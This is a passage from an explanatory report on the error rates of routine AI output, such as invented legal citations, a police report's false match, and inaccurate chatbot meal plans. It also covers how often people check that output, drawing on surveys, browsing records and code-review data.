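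The errors came to light because somebody leaked the report. The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about its claims of disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and published its story in late November. On 1 December the MPs asked Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, about the reference to the West Ham match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied the reference came from AI. On 6 January he told them it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, more than eleven weeks after his force had given the group the report.

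When asked where the claim had come from, Guildford gave a wrong answer based on advice from within the force. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, but it also understood that others in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban. According to the IOPC's August 2026 update, the 24 October report "underpinned" the decision, but the group had decided eight days earlier. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not contain the report's new inaccuracies. At most, the match helped the police defend the ban when the group reconsidered it.

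Other AI output may have mattered more. The Home Affairs Committee found that police had also used an AI search for some of the questionable information in a letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter described people being thrown into a river in Amsterdam and disorder aimed at Muslim communities, though the committee doesn't specify which of the letter's claims came from AI. The Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal.

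Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. Guildford later called the police figure a "professional assumption". Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The police might therefore have recommended the ban without AI, but officers who already thought the fans dangerous had less reason to question a search result that supported their view.

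Searching for past fixtures is clerical work, but the result was used to help decide who could attend a public event. The force's acting chief constable later acknowledged that its approach had damaged relations with the Jewish community. Guildford retired in January 2026, according to LBC's *Former West Midlands Police chief facing gross misconduct probe*. By August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people, including Guildford and the staff member who had allegedly run the searches. It has made no findings against them yet. The inquiries cover the whole affair, so their cost cannot be attributed to one line of Copilot output.

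### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and the other side has a strong motive to look those decisions up, so courts have produced by far the largest collection of cases. Damien Charlotin, profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), maintains a public database of decisions about filings with AI-invented content. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). At the end of 2025 the total was 712 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

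A filing enters the database only after a judge or tribunal has discussed the use of AI more than in passing. The decision must also find or imply that somebody relied on invented material, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. If an opponent never looks up a false citation, or a lawyer withdraws it before the judge writes anything, it will probably not appear. The count also depends on how alert judges are and how many readers send in cases, so a threefold rise in under ten months does not mean that lawyers' error rate tripled. Definitions matter too. The total of 100 in a separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

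Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Many of the people representing themselves received only a warning. Judges have also struck out briefs, ordered training, imposed fines and reported lawyers to their professional bodies. Of the 587 entries with lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, with a median amount of $3,000. According to Charlotin's entry on *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge declined to punish anyone because the false citation came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service.

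Some courts now require written verification of citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to court rules under which filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A clerk can find the invented cases by typing each case name into a legal database, but finding the other errors takes longer because the clerk has to open the decisions and read them.

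In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark dispute in New York, a defence lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never verified the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. If his AI tools had no access to a legal database, they could check only whether a citation looked plausible, and invented citations usually look plausible.

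The judge ordered him to explain himself. His response contained another false citation, as did a reply brief he later proposed. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client, which had presumably trusted him to check the citations. The judgment ended the client's defence without a trial. In October, sixteen months after the first brief, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem.

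Judges and arbitrators can also fail to notice invented citations. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin's entry for that case names both a prosecutor and a judge under AI use and lists two invented cases. A court can strike a false citation from a brief, but once a decision relies on it, a higher court may have to cancel the decision and the parties may have to argue the matter again.

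### Why the reviews failed

Only the Sun-Times lacked a review step. Requiring someone to read bought-in sections before printing might have stopped the reading list, since a books editor could have recognised the false titles. Deloitte and West Midlands Police already had procedures, but people bypassed them. Another written rule would have done little unless someone enforced it, for instance by refusing to publish a report until a named person had confirmed each reference.

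In these three cases, the checking rate was probably the main problem, because nobody seems to have compared the output with a library catalogue or a fixture list before it went out. The *Flycatcher* lawyer's problem was the detection rate. A fourth AI review might have raised it slightly, but opening all 60 cases would have exposed every invented one. Guildford's enquiries failed in a similar way, because he relied on what colleagues told him about the source.

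The people who exposed the errors were mostly outsiders: an academic, newspaper readers, journalists and opposing lawyers. This partly reflects which cases become public. If a Deloitte reviewer had deleted the false references in June 2025, no newspaper would have written about them. The outsiders also needed access to the documents. Rudge could read Deloitte's report because the department had published it, whereas the police report reached journalists only through a leak. Outsiders may never see an internal memo with the same kind of mistake.

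## Audits of how often routine AI outputs are wrong

Unlike case reports, audits can give an error rate, because the researchers generate the outputs themselves and so know the total.

To audit menus written by chatbots, researchers first choose the chatbots and write the prompts. They then collect the menus, often through new accounts so that earlier conversations don't influence the answers. Finally, they compare each menu with a reference they treat as correct and decide how large a difference counts as an error.

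For nutrients, the reference is usually a food composition database, which lists facts such as how much potassium 100 grams of potato contains. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* instead uses dietitians' work as the reference. Written advice is harder to score. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, five raters who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer compared 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets with reference answers.

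Menu audits also differ in what they test. Some check whether the nutrient figures printed on the menu match the food it lists, and others check whether the food meets the target in the prompt. If someone asks for 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) and gets a menu correctly labelled as containing 1,500, the menu passes the first test but fails the second. Error rates from the two kinds of audit are therefore not comparable.

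### Printed nutrient figures

People whose kidneys have failed may need haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood several times a week. Potassium and phosphorus build up between sessions, so dietitians set daily limits for both.

Shi, Hamdan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, tested whether chatbots could plan meals within such limits. They used US national statistics to create 50 fictional patients, each with a weight, laboratory results, nutrient goals and a food budget. Between February and April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking Experimental and Llama 3.1 for a one-day meal plan for each patient, with portion sizes and nutrient content. They looked up the foods in government databases and counted a chatbot's stated daily total as accurate if it was within 10% of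 the database value. The table shows the percentage of accurate totals.

| Chatbot | Calories | Protein | Fibre | Calcium | Phosphorus | Potassium | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 52% | 28% | 9% | 24% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude | 38% | 34% | 24% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Gemini | 28% | 50% | 32% | 10% | 12% | 8% | 24% |
| Llama | 12% | 28% | 26% | 36% | 6% | 20% | 8% |

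Even the best chatbot gave an accurate calorie total in fewer than half of its plans. The average discrepancy was 37% for minerals and 21% for calories, protein and fibre.

All four chatbots underestimated potassium and phosphorus, which is the more dangerous kind of error for these patients. One of the fictional patients is limited to 2,900 milligrams of potassium a day. If his plan lists 2,700 but the food contains 3,300, he will exceed his limit while believing he is under it. Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and too much phosphorus contributes to heart and bone disease. Overestimating potassium would have been much less harmful, because patients would only have avoided some food they could safely eat.

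The potassium totals printed by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were within the patient's limit, allowing for the same 10% margin, in 96% to 100% of plans. Someone who compared the printed total with the dietitian's limit would have approved almost all of these plans. They would have had to look up the foods to find the error.

Some of the measured error may come from the reference data. Reviewers matched foods to database entries by name, and a "Spanish flan" with no ingredients listed could match many recipes. The US database also lacks many foods from other cuisines. These problems could explain some large discrepancies, but they explain less well why all four chatbots gave low figures for the same two minerals.

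A later study also found large errors in energy figures. Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, examined diets for polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, a hormonal condition formerly called polycystic ovary syndrome. In March 2026 they gave the anonymised data of six patients to the free versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 2.0. Each chatbot wrote a three-day plan for each woman three times, producing 216 daily menus. A dietitian who didn't know which chatbot had written each menu recalculated the nutrients with dietary software.

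In the first set of plans, the energy totals from ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral were wrong by 11% to 13% on average, and Gemini's by 62%. Gemini listed about 1,540 kcal a day for menus that contained about 1,010, while Claude's totals were about 180 kcal too low. Claude had the smallest percentage error for energy, ChatGPT for protein and Mistral for fat.

Overestimating the calories in a menu can be more dangerous than underestimating them. A woman following one of Gemini's menus would think she was on a moderate diet while eating so little that she should be under professional supervision.

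Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots get such totals wrong partly because they predict likely text instead of calculating. They propose leaving the arithmetic to conventional software and using the language model only for the conversation.

### Menus that miss their target

Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, checked whether AI-generated menus contained the energy the user had asked for. For this study, part of the 3(LM)Diet project, Dobrowolski imitated an ordinary user in Poland with a free account and no training in nutrition. In May 2026, Dobrowolski asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Microsoft 365 Copilot (based on GPT-5) for 35-day menus for a healthy young adult, at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day.

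All three chatbots fell short at every target, typically by 284 to 546 kcal a day. The study's counts add up to only 71 of 315 daily menus (23%) that came within 10% of the target.

Which chatbot came closest depended on the calorie target. At 2,000 kcal, Gemini was typically 460 kcal short and none of its 35 menus came within 10% of the target, while ChatGPT and Copilot were about 300 kcal short. At 3,000 kcal, Gemini was the closest, at 371 kcal short, and Copilot was the furthest off, at 546 kcal short.

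Dobrowolski attributes the shortfall mainly to too little fat, partly because some menus left out the fat used for cooking. A cook who fries potatoes will add oil even if the menu doesn't list it, so the meal may contain more energy than estimated. But people often leave some of their food, which would increase the shortfall.

The adolescent study, by researchers at Istanbul Atlas University, also found that the chatbots' menus provided too little energy, but these menus had too much fat. The researchers asked five free chatbots for three-day menus for four fictional 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese, according to RTTNews' *Study Finds AI Chatbots Recommend Low-Calorie Diets For Teenagers* (2026). Fat supplied 41% to 45% of the energy in many of these menus, compared with 20% to 30% on average in the Polish ones. The News International's *AI chatbots give teens dangerous diet advice,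 study finds* reports an energy shortfall of about 700 kcal a day. Dietitians warned that such a diet could impair growth and weaken bones.

People with phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Too much can damage the brain, but everyone needs some, especially growing children. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* reports a February 2026 test of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on eight simulated PKU patients. Of the 48 one-day plans, 36 contained less phenylalanine than prescribed. Dietitians rated plans higher when the prompts gave detailed clinical instructions than when they gave little information.

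Other researchers have had better results. Dobrowolski cites a 2025 study by Kaçar and colleagues in which 7 of 10 ChatGPT menus came within 10% of the energy target, and another study in which one-day menus had values close to the target. The paper on adolescents describes a systematic review in which most studies found ChatGPT's accuracy satisfactory, and some results were as good as those of human dietitians. Chatbots may do worse on longer plans, and studies define "satisfactory" differently.

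### Safety ratings and repeated runs

Çalık and colleagues also had two independent dietitians rate the first plan each chatbot wrote for each woman, 24 plans in all. The dietitians scored ten criteria, including energy, fibre and clarity, and converted the total to a 0–100 scale. They also looked for eight warning signs, such as unclear portions or a promise of a cure. The researchers counted a warning sign only if both dietitians marked it.

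| Chatbot | Average error in printed energy | Median score | Warning signs in six plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 92.5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.9% | 83.8 | 9 |
| Mistral 2.0 | 11.9% | 68.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 62.5 | 28 |

Of the 24 plans, 21 had at least one warning sign, though not all 21 were necessarily dangerous. The most common sign was that fat provided less than 20% or more than 40% of the energy, which the researchers treat as a reason for a professional to review the plan. A more serious sign appeared in all six of Gemini's plans, which were listed as providing at least 1,400 kcal a day but contained less than 1,200. With only six patients, the differences in score between any two chatbots could be due to chance.

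The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent each chatbot's plans were when the same prompt was repeated. It is close to 1 if a chatbot gives the same woman nearly the same nutrients each time, and about 0 if her three plans differ from each other as much as plans for different women do. ChatGPT scored between 0.57 and 0.83, depending on the nutrient. The other three chatbots scored below 0.5 on every nutrient, although six patients are too few for precise estimates.

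Each run can suggest new dishes, but the energy provided shouldn't change much, because the woman's needs haven't changed. A canteen manager who has checked one week's menu can serve it again with some confidence but, because outputs vary, can't assume that the same prompt will produce an equally good menu next week.

Switching chatbots can change a plan even more. *Exploratory benchmarking of AI-generated diet plans for inherited protein metabolism disorders* compares plans from ChatGPT and Gemini for the same simulated child with PKU. ChatGPT's plan supplied 243% of the reference protein intake for the child's age and Gemini's supplied 90%, so the two plans are unlikely to both be suitable.

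### Allergens

In the best-known allergen audit, *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) had the chatbot write 56 diets for fictional people with food allergies. They judged ChatGPT generally accurate but capable of producing harmful diets. Niszczota told Fox News, in a story reposted by Mammoth Times, that four of the 56 diets (7.1%) contained a forbidden allergen, because ChatGPT had put almond milk in nut-free diets. With so few diets, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%.

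Nobody seems to have repeated this count with 2026 chatbots. The haemodialysis study included one patient with a peanut allergy and one with a fish allergy, too few to calculate a rate. Çalık and colleagues left allergies out of their prompts.

The most similar newer test covers coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that also requires strict avoidance. *Can AI Be Trusted for Celiac Disease Education* (Celiac Disease Foundation, 2026) reports on a study of three chatbots in which 13% to 24% of responses contained errors. The chatbots did worse on practical diet management, particularly on preventing cross-contact, which happens when gluten gets into safe food from a shared toaster or chopping board. A cook could therefore follow a correct gluten-free recipe and still make a diner ill.

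*Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* reports that GPT-4 gave some invalid product recommendations to people with contact dermatitis, including products that could trigger a related reaction. The paper advises patients to check the chatbot's suggestions against current labels or an allergen database.

Chatbots did much better on questions about treatment. *Guideline adherence and safety of AI chatbots in allergology* reports scores of 20 out of 20 for ChatGPT 5.0, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash on simulated cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. But treating a reaction is a different task from finding the ingredient that would cause it, so these scores don't show how often the same chatbots would leave shrimp paste off a canteen's allergen list.

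### Answers to health questions

Chatbots also answer everyday questions about health, and here the error rate depends heavily on how the researchers phrase the question.

HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in BMJ Open. In February 2025 they asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that they rated highly problematic.

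According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Such a stress test helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often everyday health answers are wrong. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors.

Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* covers a larger test, published in The Lancet Digital Health in January 2026. Researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. Some prompts used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The models accepted the misinformation about a third of the time overall, but the rate was about 9% when a claim was in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% when the same claim was in formal clinical language.

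This difference matters for office work because people often give chatbots formal documents to summarise. If a discharge note already contains a mistake, its professional wording may make the chatbot less likely to flag it. The test measured how models respond to errors already in a document, not how often they add new ones when writing medical notes.

### Why one error rate does not apply to another task

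Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 19 out of 20 on every allergy and asthma case, but its energy totals in the ovarian syndrome study were wrong by 62% on average. This is probably because treatment guidelines for anaphylaxis appear in many texts, so a model can learn them as a pattern, while it has to calculate the energy content of a new menu from the ingredients.

Error rates can also differ within one task. In the haemodialysis study, plans for patients who preferred a particular cuisine averaged 1 usability error each, such as a dish with no ingredients listed, compared with 0.48 for the others. *LLM-based healthiness?* (2026) reports that the desserts and snacks in a set of AI-generated recipes had the worst nutritional quality. A canteen that serves Thai curries and puddings could therefore see more errors than an average rate suggests.

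A canteen could audit its own menus instead, but a small sample can be falsely reassuring. If the manager checks 30 randomly chosen menus and finds no allergen errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The manager would need to check about 300 menus without finding an error to rule out a rate above 1%.

### Wrong figures and harmful meals

A wrong nutrient figure doesn't always make a meal harmful. For example, a patient may have a potassium limit of 2,900 milligrams. If a meal plan lists 1,500 milligrams and the food contains 1,800, the figure is about 17% too low, but the patient is still well below the limit. If another plan lists 2,850 milligrams and the food contains 3,000, the figure is only 5% too low, but the patient exceeds the limit. The 10% rule counts only the first figure as an error.

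Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical significance of their threshold is unclear. Harm also depends on how well the patient's kidneys work and whether the excess recurs daily. Neither they nor Çalık and colleagues gave the meals to patients, so their audits don't show how often such meals would make people ill.

The error rate p in the slip-through formula counts only mistakes that matter for how the output is used. In the haemodialysis study, 60% to 92% of potassium totals were off by more than 10%, depending on the chatbot. A clinic would need to decide which errors matter for its patients before using those percentages as p.

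A cook could notice some of the errors that these audits found. Shi and colleagues found composite foods with no clear ingredients, such as "Chinese bun", in 20% to 70% of plans, depending on the chatbot. Between 8% and 38% of plans had instructions too vague to follow, such as a homemade shepherd's pie without a recipe. A third of ChatGPT's plans contained odd advice, such as drinking "shots" of olive oil. Dobrowolski had to ask ChatGPT and Gemini to clarify the weights of ingredients, and a cook would notice a missing weight when measuring them. A cook who knows about the allergy could also spot almond milk in a nut-free diet.

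A cook would not notice a low potassium total or a shortfall of 500 kcal, and the mistakes a cook could see were a poor guide to these errors. Llama and Gemini had fewer usability errors than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's printed figures were the most accurate overall. Only 12% of Llama's calorie totals and 8% of Gemini's potassium totals were accurate to within 10%. A kitchen that chose the chatbot with the clearest recipes could therefore have ended up with worse figures.

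### Results from older and newer models

These menu audits tested models available between early 2023 and May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The percentages in the haemodialysis study come from chatbots of early 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as error rates for late 2026. A newer system that looks up each food in a database and calculates the total with ordinary software might avoid many of the errors in printed figures.

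Newer models were still making errors in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 wrote menus that were typically 289 to 478 kcal short, and the PKU study found frequent deviations with models that were recent in February. Shi and colleagues describe their results as broadly similar to those for earlier models. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different prompts, patients and definitions of error.

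People also don't always use the newest model. Dobrowolski's free Gemini account ran 2.5 Flash in May 2026, three months after the PKU researchers used Gemini 3. It isn't always clear which version a study tested. Çalık and colleagues reported the labels shown on the websites, so "ChatGPT-4" may not identify the exact version that wrote the menus.

The most direct way to measure progress is to give the same prompts to a newer model and analyse its menus the same way. Dobrowolski has published the exact prompts and the generated menus, so other researchers can repeat the Polish test. Repeating the 2023 allergen test would be especially useful, since its 7.1% figure comes from a chatbot more than three years old.

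## Surveys and usage records on how often people check

Surveys generally suggest a higher checking rate, k, than browsing records do, partly because the two cover different tasks and count different actions as a check.

Checking can mean anything from reading a page to looking up every figure on it, and many surveys count both. A canteen manager who reads a menu for typing mistakes would count as having checked it, but won't discover that the curry paste contains shrimp without comparing the menu with the label on the tub.

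### Edits to AI output in the Epoch AI poll

The survey with the strongest sample is a July 2026 poll by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports the answers of 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% that they didn't change at all. They revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

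Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so the poll doesn't depend on volunteers who like technology. The margin of error is 3 percentage points for the whole sample, according to Ipsos (2026). It is wider for the editing results, because only people who use AI for a task could answer how much they edit. For example, only 25% of workers who maintain records use AI to do it.

Epoch AI asked about editing for each task, not for each document, so someone who drafts fifty emails a day with AI probably counts the same as someone who drafts one a month. The 66% describes how workers usually treat AI output. The share of all documents treated that way could be higher or lower.

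The amount of editing doesn't prove whether anyone checked an output. A cook might compare a recipe card with a trusted cookbook, find it correct and use it unchanged. If 5% of cards were wrong, a cook who checked every card perfectly would still find nothing to correct in 95% of them. A manager might also rewrite a menu in a friendlier tone without looking at the allergen marks. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

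The poll suggests that people look at most AI output. Workers reported at least some editing for about nine outputs in ten, and someone who makes even a minor edit has usually opened the text. But a worker who corrects a comma may never think about whether the figures are right.

Pollsters would have to keep asking the same question to measure whether people are editing AI outputs less over time. Epoch AI began a monthly survey in October, and it cautions in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that it changed the wording of several questions after July, which may affect the answers.

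### Ever skipping a check and usually skipping it

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed online panels in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked respondents whether they evaluate AI output. The sample included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, and the results below cover those who use AI at work.

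The study asked "At your work, how often have you…" about a list of behaviours. For "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. For "Made mistakes in your work due to AI", 44% answered never, 25% rarely, and 31% sometimes, often or very often. The study's headline figures of 66% and 56% include everyone who did not answer "never".

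The 66% is therefore the share of workers who have ever skipped an evaluation, which can be very different from the share of outputs that go unchecked. If 100 employees each use AI 100 times and 66 of them skip one check each, the group checks 99% of its outputs. If those 66 skip 90 checks each, the group checks only 41% of its outputs, but the share of workers who have ever skipped a check is still 66%.

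People who use AI more often have more chances to skip a check. In the same study, students were more likely than employees to have relied on AI output without evaluating it (76% versus 66%), but also slightly more likely to evaluate AI critically on a regular basis (52% versus 48%). More frequent use could explain both results, since 83% of students used AI regularly, compared with 58% of employees. It may also explain differences in careless use between industries, because Gillespie and colleagues found none after accounting for how often people used AI.

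Another set of questions comes closer to measuring k. The researchers asked employees how often they do five things, including checking that AI output is accurate before using it. Averaged over the five, 48% answered "most of the time" or "always", 47% "rarely" or "sometimes", and 5% "never".

Turning these answers into a checking rate requires assumptions about what the words mean. If the top group checks 60% to 100% of outputs and the middle group checks 10% to 50%, the average worker checks about a third to 70% of outputs. The estimate is rough because two of the five questions are about whether the use is appropriate or ethical, not whether the output is accurate.

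The figures on mistakes are a weaker guide to how often people check, because people can report only the mistakes they found out about and checking doesn't prevent every mistake. In the Australian results, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57% of workers said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, but 59% said they had made mistakes because of AI. At least a few of those who made mistakes must therefore have said they had never skipped an evaluation.

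### The Resume Now poll

Resume Now, which sells a tool for writing résumés, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through the online platform Pollfish in December 2025. Its *AI Oversight Gap Report* found that 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, 25% said they review it most of the time, and 40% said every time.

This poll is weaker evidence. Resume Now doesn't describe any random sampling or weighting. It reports that 59% of respondents had not used AI tools for work, but presents the review figures as shares of "workers" and doesn't say whether these non-users answered the review question. If they did, many of the answers describe what people imagine they would do. Although only 40% said they had used AI for work, 52% said AI plays some role in their working week, so respondents may have understood the questions differently.

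The 35% also combines two groups: 18% who usually trust the output as it is and 17% who review it only when something seems off. The second group's checks would mostly cover visible errors. They might look twice at an order for 150 kilograms of rice, but they would have no reason to review a plausible menu that leaves out an allergen.

### Memory and the wish to look careful

Survey answers also depend on memory. Workers may remember discovering an invented reference better than the many times they pasted in a paragraph without reading it closely. They may also not want to admit carelessness. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, but they still think it may understate how often employees use AI carelessly.

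Both problems would make the checking rate look too high. Other errors could make it look too low, because a cook who notices an absurd quantity while reading a recipe may not count that as a check. Epoch AI's question about editing probably puts less pressure on people to look careful, since few would be embarrassed to say that a draft needed little work.

### Clicks on the sources of search summaries

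Browsing records don't depend on people's memory. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, which appears above the ordinary results and links to its sources. The data covered 68,879 searches, according to PPC Land.

The Decoder reports that when search results included an AI summary, people clicked a source link in it only 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary, compared with 15% without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26%, compared with 16% without one).

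Even if every click was a check, people checked the summary by opening a page in at most about 9% of these searches. Some of those clicks probably had other purposes, such as buying something. But users might also check a summary by searching again or asking a colleague, which this figure doesn't include.

Many summaries also don't need checking. A cook who looks up how many grams are in an ounce can reasonably stop reading there. Google may show summaries more often for questions with short answers, which would explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%. The browsing data don't record whether anyone acted on what they read, so the low click rate can't be applied to menus or reports that people go on to use.

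### Fact-checking in chatbot conversations

Conversations with a chatbot show whether users question its answers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used its own models to record whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

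About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. In these conversations, users gave more instructions but questioned the result less. They were 14.5 percentage points more likely than users in other conversations to specify a format, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

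Anthropic suggests that polished output may look finished, but it also offers less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as a web page design. Users may also check elsewhere, for instance by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. If the manager compares the menu with the labels in the storeroom, the conversation won't include that check.

Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample also leaves out people who asked one question, copied the answer and left. These users may be the least likely to check. The differences between conversations therefore suggest when people question Claude less, but they don't show how often AI users in general check answers.

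### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of checking. A programmer submits a proposed code change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before the change becomes part of the product. The records show whether another person reviewed the change, but not whether the programmer read the AI-written code before submitting it.

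*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

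The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. On these rounded figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number without any human review grew about ninefold.

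Automated AI review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The overall checking rate, k, includes checks by software as well as by people, so it may not have fallen at all. But checking shifted from people toward AI, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

An approval without comment, like an unedited document, doesn't show whether anyone checked the work. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the pull request without reading it. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had little time for the extra work.

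The fall in human review didn't produce an obvious rise in errors. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. But a merge shows only that a change was accepted, which is more likely if reviewers are less strict. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, so a hidden fault could stay in the code without affecting either figure. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

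The records also don't show that reviewers were more careless with AI code than human code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, accounting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive human review and got about 9% more comments. Human review became less common across the company as the volume grew. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so firms that adopted AI more slowly may not have seen the same decline.

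### Code review in other projects

Results from other software projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for the gap.

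Review was much rarer for a group the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their review rate fell below 30% overall, and to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout the period. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between these contributors and others.

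*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the opposite of the pattern for pull requests written by people alone. This is surprising because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

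*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) gives some evidence that people do check AI outputs. Pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined received more comments on average than those from people, even though developers merged the agents' work faster. The extra comments could mean closer attention or more complicated tasks, and the faster merging could mean less careful review or smaller changes.

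### Checking rates by type of task

The estimates differ greatly depending on the task and on what counts as a check.

| Use of AI | What counts as a check | Estimated checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | Opening a source or an ordinary result | At most about 9% |
| Office tasks, by workers' own account | Looking at the output and editing it at least slightly | About 90% |
| Work in general, by workers' own account | Evaluating the output | About 35% to 70% |
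| Code at the company that doubled its output | Any review by a colleague | 68% |
| The same company's code | A written comment by a colleague | 21% |
| AI-assisted code at the 224 organisations | Review by another person | About 70% |
| Code from fleet operators | Review by another person | About 30% to 40% |

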